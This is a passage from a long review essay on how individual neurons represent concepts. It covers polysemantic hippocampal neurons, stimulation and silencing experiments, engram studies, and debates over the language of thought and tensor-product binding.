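In *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, Yan, Hayden and colleagues (2026) recorded 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients listening to six podcasts (7,346 words in 47 minutes). They drew the boldest conclusion of this kind, that the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, and that the hippocampus probably uses superposition.

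The team's evidence includes a comparison with simulated concept cells, which they built to match Waydo and colleagues' estimates of sparseness. In the real neurons, the correlation between neural and semantic distances grew as the team included more cells, but in the simulated ones it stayed near zero. A strictly localist code should give a correlation near zero, because if every word has its own cells, all pairs of different words are equally far apart, and "dog" is as far from "puppy" as from "galaxy". The simulation therefore tests that code well, but it is a weaker test of the concept cells other laboratories report, which are somewhat more likely to respond to two items when the items are associated.

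The team then used an algorithm to sort the population's tuning into 13 modules, each a different weighting of the neurons, and looked at the words that drove each module most. Those words were closer in meaning than a random set in only one module. They were indistinguishable from random in eight modules and more scattered than random in four. This is the most direct evidence against neurons that specialise in kinds of meaning, and it conflicts with the finding of prefrontal neurons that respond to one domain of meaning.

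The team's measures of sparseness are harder to interpret. The usual formula for how selectively a neuron responds across words is

S = 1 − (mean firing rate)² / (mean of the squared firing rates),

which is near 1 for a cell that fires to a single word and 0 for a cell that fires equally to all of them. The real neurons averaged 0.37, and the simulated concept cells were much sparser. But background firing has a large effect on this number. A cell that responds to 0.5% of words with 10 spikes a second and is otherwise silent scores 0.995. Give the same cell a background rate of 1 spike a second and it scores 0.27, which is denser than the average real neuron. So the comparison depends heavily on how much background activity the simulated cells had. The real values also varied a lot (a standard deviation of 0.31), which leaves room for a minority of very selective cells.

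### Fifty thousand predicted responses

The most striking pictures in Yan and Hayden's account show neurons with several separate peaks of preference scattered over a map of 50,000 nouns. The patients heard only the nouns in the podcasts. The team fitted an encoding model to each neuron's responses to those nouns, using 100 numbers per word, and used it to predict responses to the rest.

A model of this type has only one preferred direction. Its prediction rises steadily along that direction, and separate peaks appear when words that score highly on it lie in different parts of a two-dimensional map. In that sense each neuron has a single label, although the label is a direction in a space of word vectors and probably has no name in English. Simulated concept cells produced narrow peaks on the same map, so the method can detect specialised neurons. The results held when the team repeated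 the analysis with a model that favours a few strong weights.

The finding that a neuron's preferred nouns are *more* scattered than chance is less certain. The team compared the nouns the model ranked highest with random nouns. But nouns at the extremes of any direction tend to be unusual, and in a space where most vectors bunch together, unusual nouns may lie far apart whatever the neuron is doing. Fitting the same model to shuffled spikes and measuring how scattered its top-ranked nouns are would be a stricter comparison.

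The effect of context raises a similar problem. In all 15 patients, neurons' tuning differed more between stories than between random halves of one story. But random halves are interleaved, so any slow fluctuation in a neuron's firing affects both and makes them look alike. Yan and Hayden found that tuning didn't differ more between stories further apart in time, which argues against steady drift but not against fluctuations within a story. The population's arrangement of words was partly stable across stories. For nouns that appeared in two stories, the distances between them in one story correlated with those in the other at 0.21 on average, and at about 0 when the team mismatched the words.

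### The same meaning in two languages

By studying bilingual people, researchers can keep the meaning of speech roughly the same while changing nearly everything about its sound. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes recordings from the hippocampus of four patients who had learned both English and Spanish by about age five. The patients heard matched stories in both languages, read short phrases aloud and talked with native speakers.

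A few percent of neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and "amigos". These are the best candidates for symbols in any of the language studies. Most of the other neurons had largely unrelated tuning in English and Spanish. Yet the distances between neural responses to different words were preserved across the two languages, so if "dog" was close to "cat", "perro" was close to "gato".

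A made-up example with two neurons shows how both can be true.

| Word | Neuron 1, English | Neuron 2, English | Neuron 1, Spanish | Neuron 2, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog / perro | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| cat / gato | 12 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| galaxy / galaxia | 35 | 20 | 20 | 35 |

Neuron 1 distinguishes "galaxy" from the other words in English but not in Spanish, and neuron 2 does the reverse. The Spanish points are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances between words are the same in both languages. "Dog" and "cat" are 4.5 apart, and "dog" and "galaxy" are 25 apart. A downstream cell that fires when neuron 1 exceeds 30 would respond to "galaxy" but not to "galaxia". Yan gives this as the reason the two languages don't interfere. *Mirror manifolds* describes a similar arrangement for speaking and listening, whose codes overlap only partly.

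*Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language* (Ojemann, 2013) reviewed evidence that individual neurons take part in different networks for naming things in different languages.

Yan interprets the result as one map of meaning, seen from a different angle in each language. The result may show less than that, because distances are easy to preserve. If each neuron added up a random mixture of the dimensions of meaning, with a different mixture for each language, a large enough population would still keep the distances roughly the same, since the distortions of individual neurons average out. Similar information about meaning would then reach the hippocampus from both languages, but no stored map would need to exist. The study also had only four participants and two related languages, as Yan points out.

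These findings support the units claim better than the mapping claim. "Dog" and "perro" may well share a unit of content, but most neurons don't encode that unit in a fixed way.

### Before the word is spoken

Activity that comes before a word can't be a response to hearing it. Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, recorded from the frontal and temporal cortex of eight people in unscripted conversation. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks*, the patients produced 10,460 words in 1,895 sentences while the team followed 579 neurons. Software labelled each word's part of speech, its grammatical relations, and its depth in the sentence. (In "the dog that chased the cat slept", "cat" is deeper than "slept" because it sits in a clause inside the subject.)

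About 9% of the neurons preferred a part of speech, 10% tracked grammatical relations such as subject or object, and 16% tracked syntactic depth. Activity peaked about a second before the word was spoken and also reflected up to five earlier words. Models given scrambled sentences could no longer predict this activity.

A reductionist looking for a neuron for *grandmother* should perhaps also look for one for *subject of the verb*, since a sentence needs both concepts and grammatical roles. Cai and colleagues found cells that seem to respond to such roles, but the evidence shows only a tendency.

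Only about 2% of neurons carried both grammar and meaning, but this may not be the division of labour that Dolan presents it as. If 16% of neurons track depth and 14% track meaning (the share in Jamali and colleagues' first ten patients), and the two are unrelated, chance predicts an overlap of 2.2%. A real division of labour would make the overlap clearly smaller than that.

### Why the stories don't show concept cells

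Some cells fire to every photograph of Jennifer Aniston, while others from the same structure fire to a jumble of words that changes from one story to the next. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Waydo and colleagues estimate that even the cells in picture sessions respond to about a hundred things each, on average, which makes them polysemantic in a loose sense. Researchers still dispute whether the things a cell responds to go together and whether most cells are this selective.

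The two kinds of experiment differ in ways that would push the results apart even if the cells were identical.

| | Picture sessions | Story sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Items | about 100 people, places and things, some chosen for the patient | thousands of running words, the same for everyone |
| Pace | one second per picture | one word every 0.38 seconds |
| Repeats | six | however often the story uses the word |
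| Neurons that count | those that pass a strict threshold | all, through a fitted model |

The pace of speech may matter most. Concept cells respond late, and the 2005 study counted their spikes for up to a second after the picture appeared. In a podcast, about two more words begin during that second. A cell that responded only to "Paris" would still be firing during the next few words, and the analysis would attribute some of its spikes to them. The cell would then wrongly appear broadly tuned and sensitive to context.

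Familiarity has the same effect. The pictures were familiar to the patients, but the people in a stranger's podcast are not. At the rate of the 2005 study, only about four of 498 neurons would respond to both a thing and its written name, and those four would have nothing to respond to unless the stories mentioned their items. Yan and Hayden's data therefore reveal little about such cells and more about the other 494, most of which would have been set aside as unresponsive in a picture session.

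The threshold hides graded responses. A neuron that fires strongly to one picture, moderately to a related one and weakly to a third looks all-or-none if only the first response passes the threshold. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* tested this by analysing spikes in real time and choosing each new stimulus for its similarity in meaning to those that had already driven the cell. Concept cells had graded tuning curves, which were steepest in the hippocampus, and continuous word vectors described the population better than categories did. This is probably the best link between the two literatures. It also weakens the reductionist case, since a symbol is supposed to be discrete, though a cell with a steep enough curve could behave much like a symbol.

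**Brain region** explains less. It might account for why cells in prefrontal cortex each responded to one domain while those in the hippocampus responded to a mix. But the concept-cell studies also recorded from the hippocampus, so region can't explain why the results there disagree.

The findings on context seem at first to contradict each other directly. In Rey and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the cells for a person or place responded alike in both stories, and fewer than 1% of the initially unresponsive neurons responded selectively to a person in one particular story. Yan and Hayden found that a model in which the preceding words reshape a neuron's tuning outperformed one in which they only add to its firing. About a quarter of all their neurons showed an effect only in the reshaping model.

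However, Rey and colleagues kept the *person* the same, and Yan and Hayden kept the *word* the same. "Mother" refers to different women in different podcasts, so a cell that stood for one of them should respond in one story and not the other. Researchers who label spikes by word would call that cell context-dependent. The homophones in the prefrontal study are a similar case, because a cell for male children must use the sentence to tell "son" from "sun". *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* supports this reading. Cells selective for a particular noun fired again when the patient read a pronoun that referred to it, so they were following the referent across different words.

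That can't be the whole explanation, since most nouns in a story aren't names of people. Kolibius, Josselyn and Hanslmayr (2025), in *On the origin of memory neurons in the human hippocampus*, propose that a neuron first stands for a whole episode and becomes a concept neuron as later memories overlap with the first. On this account, a patient who has seen Jackie Chan in many films would have cells that respond to him in any context, but would not have such cells for a stranger in a podcast.

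### An experiment that would decide

Researchers need to run both protocols on the same neurons. They could screen with pictures in the morning, then play ordinary stories and fit an encoding model to every neuron they can isolate. Later that day, they would play each neuron's 20 highest-ranked nouns according to its model, 20 from the middle of the ranking, and the spoken names of any pictures it responded to. They would play each word alone, with a second between words, and also within several different sentences. Playing the 40 nouns alone, ten times each, would take under seven minutes. Niediek and colleagues followed single units through a night, so recording from the same neuron for a day seems feasible.

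If the top-ranked nouns drive the cell when presented one at a time, despite coming from unrelated parts of the vocabulary, the polysemantic account describes the cell's actual responses as well as a model's predictions. If only the item from the picture session drives it, the unrelated nouns ranked highly because of overlapping words or the model. A mixture seems most likely, with a few cells sharply tuned to very familiar people and places and a large majority with shallow tuning to many things. The mapping claim would then hold for a small part of mental content, but not for the ordinary vocabulary that people do most of their thinking with.

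One more condition would distinguish neurons that respond to a word from neurons that respond to what it refers to. The patient would hear two stories in which "my brother" means a different well-known man. A neuron that carries the concept of one of these men should fire when "my brother" means him but not when it means the other man. It should also fire when the story calls him by his name or just "he".

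## Stimulating and silencing neurons

To find out whether the brain uses the information that a decoder can extract from neurons' firing, researchers have to change the firing and see whether the animal behaves differently.

### Current through an electrode

The oldest way to stimulate neurons is microstimulation, which passes a small current through the tip of an electrode so that the neurons around it fire. The experimenter chooses where to stimulate but can't select which cells there fire. This matters less in the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex than in most places, because over 90% of the neurons there are tuned to the direction of motion, and neighbouring cells mostly prefer the same direction.

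*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment that Salzman, Britten and Newsome ran on three monkeys. The monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving in one direction while the rest flickered at random, and then looked towards one of two lights to report which way the dots had moved. On a random half of the trials, an electrode in the brain delivered a current of 10 microamps while the dots were visible. A current that weak should directly excite only cells within about 85 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of the electrode's tip. If the brain treats those cells' firing as evidence of motion in the direction they respond to most, the monkey should report that direction more often.

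The current had a significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites, and at 29 of those it pushed the monkey's reports towards the site's preferred direction. The effect was as large as if 7.7% more of the dots had moved that way at one site, and 20.1% more at another. Two sites only 250 micrometres apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's reports in opposite directions. The effect shrank or vanished when the dots appeared in a part of the monkey's view that the stimulated cells didn't cover.

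So the brain uses these cells' firing, which is functionality in Pohl and colleagues' sense. But the current drove a whole cluster of cells, and the monkey had only two answers to choose from. In a later version of the experiment, monkeys could report any direction. Cells with very different preferred directions then jointly influenced the answer, as expected if the brain combines their signals (the population vector is one way to do this) rather than following only the most active cluster.

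In another monkey experiment, the effect of stimulation depended on the task. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes a site in a neighbouring motion area whose cells preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward motion. Stimulating it made the monkey more likely to answer "clockwise" when the choice was about rotation, and "rightward" when it was about straight movement. If the activity were a symbol for one of these, it should have kept that meaning in both tasks. A reductionist could reply that the current excited a mixture of clockwise cells and rightward cells, and stimulation with an electrode can't rule that out.

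### One neuron in a rat

In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht reported an experiment on single neurons in the rat's barrel cortex, the part of the touch cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The rats first learned to report microstimulation there. They reported it by breaking an infrared beam with the tongue, according to *What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement*. Houweling and Brecht then made one neuron at a time fire a short train of spikes, and mixed these trials with trials without stimulation.

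The rats responded significantly more often when a neuron had fired. The barrel cortex has roughly 400,000 neurons, so it is surprising that firing just one made any difference. But the stimulation induced a response in only about 5% of trials, and the reaction times were long and variable. The rats had also learned to report any stimulation, so a response shows only that the rat noticed something.

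Stimulating neurons that were probably inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects than stimulating excitatory ones. This fits poorly with the idea that each neuron is a label, because inhibitory neurons act by suppressing other cells. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong activity in a single very sensitive neuron can also help a rat detect a real touch. They infer that the readout gives extra weight to inhibitory neurons and to deep-layer cortical cells that respond strongly to touch.

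Individual spikes come nearest to having a fixed meaning in neurons much closer to the muscles. In the facial nucleus, which drives the muscles of the face, each spike of a neuron causes a very similar twitch after a fixed delay. The effect of a spike in the motor cortex, by contrast, depends on the other spikes around it.

### Light aimed at chosen cells

Optogenetics gives experimenters much better control. They insert a microbial gene for a light-sensitive protein into neurons. When light hits it, the protein lets charged particles into the cell and the neuron fires. (Other light-sensitive proteins silence the neuron instead.) Ordinary light spreads through the tissue and activates every cell that has the protein.

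To target chosen cells, researchers use an infrared laser whose light affects the protein only where two photons arrive almost together, which happens only at the focus. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application* describes the most widely used method, in which a device called a spatial light modulator shapes the beam into a hologram with one bright spot on each target neuron, and the spots then sweep in spirals over the cell bodies. Researchers can film the cells at the same time with a second laser. In *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, a cell's response fell quickly as the spot moved 10, 20 and 30 micrometres away.

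Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, used this method to repeat the rat experiment in mice and count the activated neurons. The mice learned to lick when diffuse light activated their barrel cortex, then when spots of light hit 200 chosen neurons, and finally when the spots hit as few as five. Fewer than half of the targeted neurons responded, so the team counted only those that did.

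The mice's detection rate rose from 10% to 90% of its full range as the number of active cells increased from about 14 to about 37. Dalgleish and colleagues call 14 the lower bound for perception. The term is generous, because at that point a mouse does only slightly better than on trials without light. Still, 14 cells firing about ten spikes each is very little activity.

The team had picked these cells because they carried enough of the light-sensitive protein, regardless of their tuning. With practice, the mice improved at detecting stimulation of new cells about as much as of cells the team had stimulated before. They seem to have learned that extra activity in this patch of cortex means a reward, whichever cells it comes from. The experiment measures the sensitivity of the readout well, but it provides almost no evidence about what any of the 14 cells stands for.

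### Choosing cells by what they prefer

In 2019, Marshel, Kim and colleagues tested whether it matters which cells fire (*Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*). They showed mice vertical and horizontal stripes, found cells in the primary visual cortex that responded more strongly to one or the other, and then activated these cells with light while the screen was blank.

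In four untrained mice, using light to stimulate about 30 cells that preferred vertical stripes also activated other cells with the same preference. Researchers trained a classifier on how cells they had never stimulated responded to real stripes. From the activity of those same cells, it could then identify which group the light was stimulating. When the groups were chosen at random, it did no better than with no stimulation.

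Seven other mice learned to lick for one orientation and hold back for the other. One of them told the two tuned groups apart in its first session with light alone. The other six first had several sessions in which the light accompanied faint stripes, and after that they could do it without any stripes. Only one of the six could reliably tell two random groups apart at that stage. (Light also activated a smaller share of the random cells than of the tuned ones in trained mice, which may explain some of the difference.)

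The mice received rewards and punishments on the light-only trials too, so they might just have learned to lick when one arbitrary set of cells was activated. To check, the team moved to a slightly different depth and picked vertical and horizontal cells that they had never stimulated. All three mice tested this way told the new groups apart without repeating the faint-stripe sessions. The new cells had nothing obvious in common with the old ones except their preferred orientation.

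This is probably the best evidence from stimulation for a modest version of the mapping claim. There seems to be a large pool of cells for vertical stripes, and a few dozen of them can substitute for the whole pool. But orientation is much simpler than a concept like *grandmother*, and it varies continuously. A newer paper, *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, extends the result using four orientations. A decoder trained only on responses to real images could classify the activity patterns produced by stimulating neurons with light.

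In Medical Xpress' *Stanford team stimulates neurons to induce particular perceptions in mice's minds* (2019), Karl Deisseroth, whose laboratory ran the experiment, says "just 20 or so" cells are needed to induce a perception, and asks "why are we not hallucinating all the time". Part of the answer may be the steep curve that Dalgleish and colleagues measured, because a few stray spikes fall below the steep part of the curve and a few dozen cells rarely fire together by accident.

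### Pattern completion

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) also trained mice to lick for one moving pattern of stripes (the "Go" pattern) and not for another. A particular group of about 14 cells fired together for the Go pattern. The researchers stimulated two cells, the fewest in this literature, chosen from those whose activity best predicted that of the whole group. When the stripes were faint, this improved the mice's performance. When there were no stripes, it could make the mice lick, but only when the other cells in the group fired too.

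Neuroscientists call this **pattern completion**, in which part of a pattern triggers the rest. Suppose ten neurons all excite one another, and each fires when at least two of the others do. If an experimenter drives any two, the other eight fire a moment later, but if only one is driven, the others stay silent. Any of the 45 possible pairs can therefore switch on the whole group. Because a pair works only by recruiting the group, the pair does not stand for the Go pattern, and there is even less reason to look for 45 different meanings.

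It is also unclear what the group of 14 cells stands for. The same cells fired when a mouse wrongly licked in response to the other pattern. This could be misrepresentation, with the mouse mistaking one pattern for the other, or the cells could be part of the preparation for licking. The Go pattern and licking went together throughout training, as ripeness and redness did in the apple example, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

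Pattern completion doesn't explain every result. When Dalgleish and colleagues drove more cells, more of the surrounding cells went quiet, and only the number of directly driven cells reliably predicted whether the mouse would lick. Those cells were an arbitrary mix, whereas cells with the same tuning tend to excite each other more. Even among cells with the same tuning, *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* found that the network can either complete the pattern or suppress it, depending on how many cells the light drives. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a resting mouse, a few unexpected spikes in one neuron can briefly recruit a large share of its neighbours. Anyone who says that *n* cells caused a behaviour therefore needs to report what the other cells were doing.

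The effect of activating neurons also depends on the animal's state. In *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, activating visual neurons helped mice detect faint stimuli but made them worse at detecting strong ones. Both effects occurred only when the mice were engaged in the task. A symbol with a fixed meaning would not be expected to help in one case and hurt in the other. However, the same extra activity could do both if it adds to a weak signal but triggers inhibition when the signal is already strong.

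### Memories switched on with light

Some experimenters have tried to produce something closer to a thought than a simple perception of orientation or touch. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, identified place cells in mice moving through a virtual environment. Stimulating a small number of the cells that fired at locations important to the task biased the mice's behavior, so the brain seems to use place cells to navigate.

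Others have worked with **engram** cells, the neurons thought to hold the physical trace of a particular memory. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory did the best-known experiment in 2012. It relies on *c-fos*, a gene that neurons switch on after being very active. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* explains that in specially bred mice, *c-fos* activity makes a neuron produce the light-sensitive protein, unless the mouse is eating food containing the drug doxycycline. The researchers took the drug away before training, gave the mice electric shocks in a box, and put the drug back, so only neurons that had been active in the meantime carried the protein.

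The researchers then put the mice in a different box, where they had no reason to be afraid, and shone light into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The mice froze, as frightened mice do, until the light went off. Mice that had never received shocks did not freeze, although a similar share of their cells carried the light-sensitive protein. *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus* reports the same result from a later experiment with the same design, in which light had no effect on mice whose cells carried a marker without the light-sensitive part.

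Light can even bring back memories that an animal no longer recalls by itself. Mice, like people, forget what happened to them as infants. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers tagged cells in 17-day-old mice and activated them with light when the mice were 63 days old. This brought back a fear the mice had forgotten. The memory must have survived in some form, even though the mice's ordinary behaviour didn't reveal it.

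*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews what may be the most relevant experiment for the units claim. Researchers tagged cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box, then drove those cells while shocking the mice in another box. The mice later froze in the harmless box. So activity that stood for one place could be combined with shock, and the new link carried over to the real place, which is part of what a symbol has to do.

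But a box is hardly an elementary item. The tag marks whichever cells were active while the drug was absent, which can be a whole day, so the trace includes the sights, the smells and the rest of the mouse's experience. No one has broken such a trace into reusable parts. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports that the trace isn't in one place, either. It also notes that 20 pulses of light a second work well in the dentate gyrus, while 4 a second work better in another part of the hippocampus and in prefrontal cortex. To bring back a memory, the right cells therefore also have to fire at the right rate.

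It also isn't clear that the tagged hippocampal cells hold the fear. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* suggests that they may represent the box and activate amygdala cells that hold its association with the shock. If so, stimulating the hippocampal cells is enough to cause freezing even though the association is stored in the amygdala.

### What silencing can show

If a behaviour requires certain neural activity, it should fail without that activity. According to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, silencing tagged dentate gyrus cells during recall weakens the fear response. Newsome and colleagues describe an older form of the test, in which a toxin destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of a monkey's area MT. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction, but it could judge the angle of stationary stripes as well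 as before.

This still doesn't show that the destroyed cells represented motion. Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might have supplied only general excitation to another area that represented motion, which is why they went on to record and stimulate the cells. *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* warns that silencing can also disturb distant areas or produce a distracting sensation.

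The opposite result is just as hard to interpret. With daily practice, the monkey with the small lesion was back to normal within a week. Animals can also perform some touch tasks after losing the entire touch cortex. These results don't show that the missing tissue had been idle, because the animal may have switched to another route that it had used little or not at all before.

We learn even less from the loss of a single neuron. In the earlier example of 100 neurons with correlated errors, the variance of their average is 0.1090, and removing one neuron raises it to 0.1091. No behavioural test would detect that difference, yet the lost neuron carried as much information as each of the others. Losing one cell would also be harmless under a localist code with thousands of copies of each item, so this result doesn't favour either side.

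### What would support the mapping claim

Stimulating the right cells can't by itself show whether a code is localist or distributed. In the six-neuron table at the start, the localist code has one neuron for the grandmother, and the distributed code has three, each of which also helps to represent something else. Stimulating the one neuron in the localist code, or all three in the distributed code, produces the pattern for the grandmother, so both codes predict that the subject will think of her.

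The codes make different predictions about what happens to everything else when all of the grandmother's neurons go silent.

| Code | Neurons silenced | What the other items lose |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | 1 | nothing |
| Sparse | 1 and 2 | the dog loses half its pattern, the house and the apple lose nothing |
| Distributed | 1, 2 and 4 | the dog, the house and the apple each lose a third |

So the result to look for is a group of cells whose silencing removes one item and leaves similar ones intact, even when the test is hard enough to reveal small losses. The whole group has to go silent, since the loss of a few members would do nothing under any of the codes. (This experiment is much easier in an artificial network, where researchers can switch off any unit they like.)

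Stimulating the group should then bring the item back. To make that result convincing, researchers would need to give the animal many possible responses instead of two, so that "lick" can't stand in for every meaning. They should record the surrounding cells to see whether the group is acting alone or completing a larger pattern. The cells should also keep the same meaning across tasks and when the item plays a different part in a situation, unlike the site that meant both "clockwise" and "rightward".

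No experiment so far meets all of these conditions. Marshel and colleagues come closest on stimulation, but they used only two orientations and did not silence any neurons. A mouse that had learned a different response to each of ten objects would be a suitable subject, if the cells for one object were few enough and close enough together for light to reach them all.

The test is not currently feasible for concept cells. If Waydo and colleagues' estimate is even roughly right, millions of cells scattered through both temporal lobes respond to each person a patient knows. Holographic light can control perhaps a few hundred cells at a time. An electrode could excite some of the right cells, but it would also excite their neighbours, which mostly respond to other things.

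## How thoughts combine, and the search for symbols in the brain

The stimulation experiments do not show whether any group of cells keeps its meaning when the thing it stands for has a different role in a situation. Many philosophers and psychologists think the mind must contain items that do this, wherever they are in the brain. They base this view mainly on what people can think and little on recordings of neurons.

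### The language of thought

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think with mental symbols, which combine by rules into complex thoughts much as words combine into sentences. The symbols need not be words of any spoken language. In *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* (2023), Kazanina and Poeppel trace the idea back to Augustine, Aquinas and William of Ockham, and suggest "formal system of thought" as a less misleading name.

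Fodor started from the idea that thought is productive, meaning that people can form an unlimited number of new thoughts from a finite stock of concepts. Kazanina and Poeppel give the example of a reader of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who can easily imagine a rabbit taking a watch out of its waistcoat pocket. The reader already had all the concepts but had probably never combined them.

Logicians would write "John loves Mary" as LOVES(John, Mary). LOVES is a predicate with two slots, one for the lover and one for the beloved. The lover's slot has the same meaning whoever fills it, and John is the same person in either slot. Kazanina and Poeppel call this role-filler independence and illustrate it with a relay race, in which RUN applies to John during his leg and to Mary during hers.

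### Whoever can think that John loves Mary

In 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this picture to argue against the neural network models then becoming popular. They began with what they called systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

Thoughts probably have parts, because anyone who can think that John loves Mary seems able to think that Mary loves John. If both thoughts consist of the same three parts in different arrangements, anyone who has the parts and the rules for arranging them can think both. If each thought were a single unit, like a sentence memorised from a phrasebook, some people should be able to think one but not the other, just as a tourist can know a sentence in a foreign language without knowing the one that swaps its subject and object.

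Combining symbols also greatly reduces what must be stored. With 1,000 people and 100 relations, such as loving and pinching, there are about 100 million thoughts like "x loves y". A phrasebook would need an entry for each, while a language of thought needs 1,100 symbols and a rule for combining them.

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, object that what fills the slots does matter, since "Tyler loves pancakes" is an ordinary remark and "Pancakes love Tyler" is not. That is true, but people know the second sentence is odd because they understand it. The example shows that people have learned what to expect of pancakes, not that they are unable to think the strange thought.

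The argument is good evidence for the units claim, but only for units found where thoughts can be divided. It shows that *John* is a part of the thought about John and Mary, but not that *John* is elementary, because *John* might have parts of its own.

The argument from how thoughts combine is no evidence that elementary symbols map onto individual neurons. Its premises concern which thoughts people can have, and they would be just as true if brains were made of silicon. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network might well have recombinable parts, but said it would then only be implementing a language of thought, as transistors implement a computer program. On that view, a symbol could be one neuron or a pattern over a million of them.

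### The binding problem

If the mapping claim is true, and the brain has one group of cells for John, one for Mary and one for loving, then the same three groups fire when someone thinks that John loves Mary and when someone thinks that Mary loves John. Because the activity is identical, something else has to connect each person with the right role. Explaining how this happens is called the binding problem. It also comes up in vision, where a red square beside a blue circle would activate the same cells for red, blue, square and circle as a blue square beside a red circle.

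The simplest solution is to have a separate group of cells for each combination, such as John-as-lover. With 1,000 people, 100 relations and two roles, that takes 200,000 groups, and a brain has enough neurons for that. But someone who meets Zoe for the first time would need 200 new groups before they could think of her in every relation and role. John-as-lover and John-as-beloved would also share no cells, so what people learned about one would not carry over to the other. The same problem arises when each tiger has its own neuron.

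Thinking two thoughts at once creates a further problem. If someone thinks that John loves Mary and Bill loves Sue, the groups for John-as-lover, Bill-as-lover, Mary-as-beloved and Sue-as-beloved are all active. The same four groups would be active if the person thought that John loves Sue and Bill loves Mary. Telling these apart would take a group for each whole thought, which would again require the phrasebook's 100 million entries.

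### Structure without a cell for each symbol

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a way to bind fillers to roles without dedicated cells. Each person and each role is a list of numbers, which can be a pattern of activity over several neurons. Multiplying every number in a person's list by every number in a role's list binds the person to the role, and the result is called the **tensor product** of the two lists. The sum of these tensor products represents the whole thought.

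Two numbers each are enough for an example:

- John = (2, 1) and Mary = (1, 3)
- lover = (1, 1) and beloved = (1, −1)

Each binding has four products, so it takes four cells. (A negative number means firing below the cell's background rate.)

| Cell | John as lover | Mary as beloved | **John loves Mary** | Mary as lover | John as beloved | **Mary loves John** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: person's first number × role's first | 2 | 1 | **3** | 1 | 2 | **3** |
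| 2: person's first × role's second | 2 | −1 | **1** | 1 | −2 | **−1** |
| 3: person's second × role's first | 1 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 1 | **4** |
| 4: person's second × role's second | 1 | −3 | **−2** | 3 | −1 | **2** |

The two thoughts now differ, in cells 2 and 4. A readout can also recover who is in each role. The lover's first number is half the sum of cells 1 and 2, and the second is half the sum of cells 3 and 4. For "John loves Mary" that gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is John. The beloved's numbers are half the differences between the same cells, (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is Mary. The same calculation on the last column gives Mary as the lover and John as the beloved. Recovery is exact because the two role lists are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0). If they overlapped, the readout for the lover would include some of the beloved.

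None of the four cells stands for John, Mary or either role, and all four take part in every binding. Yet the thoughts have reusable parts, and the readout for the lover would work for a person it had never been used with before. If brains work like this, the units claim is true but the mapping claim is false.

The scheme needs many more cells as thoughts become more complex. Two simultaneous thoughts about who loves whom still blur together unless each whole thought is bound to its own role. In "Anna thinks that Bill said that John loves Mary", John fills a role inside a role inside a role. With 1,000 numbers per person and three roles at each level, representing John there takes 1,000 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 27,000 cells, and each further level triples the number. Later versions compress the products back into a list of the original length, but the parts can then be recovered only approximately.

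In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that the word "John" appears in the written sentence "John loves Mary", whereas John's pattern (2, 1) appears nowhere in (3, 1, 4, −2). They argued that a part that isn't present can't cause anything. As a point about mechanism this seems wrong, because a downstream neuron that adds the activity of cells 1 and 2 will respond to whoever the lover is, and that is ordinary causation. Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that the mathematics doesn't force a network to be systematic, since someone could build one that binds John to the lover's role but can't bind Mary to it. That's right, but a programmer could also write a symbolic rule that accepts only John in the first slot. Both sides still need to explain why human minds ended up with general rules.

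### Combination as something learned

Nastase and colleagues think that learning explains how thoughts combine, and that it makes built-in symbols unnecessary. Their example is the large language model, a network trained to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in vast amounts of text. The network adjusts each word's vector, layer by layer, to fit the words before it, so "game" gets a different vector after text about sport than after text about poaching. The network takes in and produces discrete words, but everything in between is continuous.

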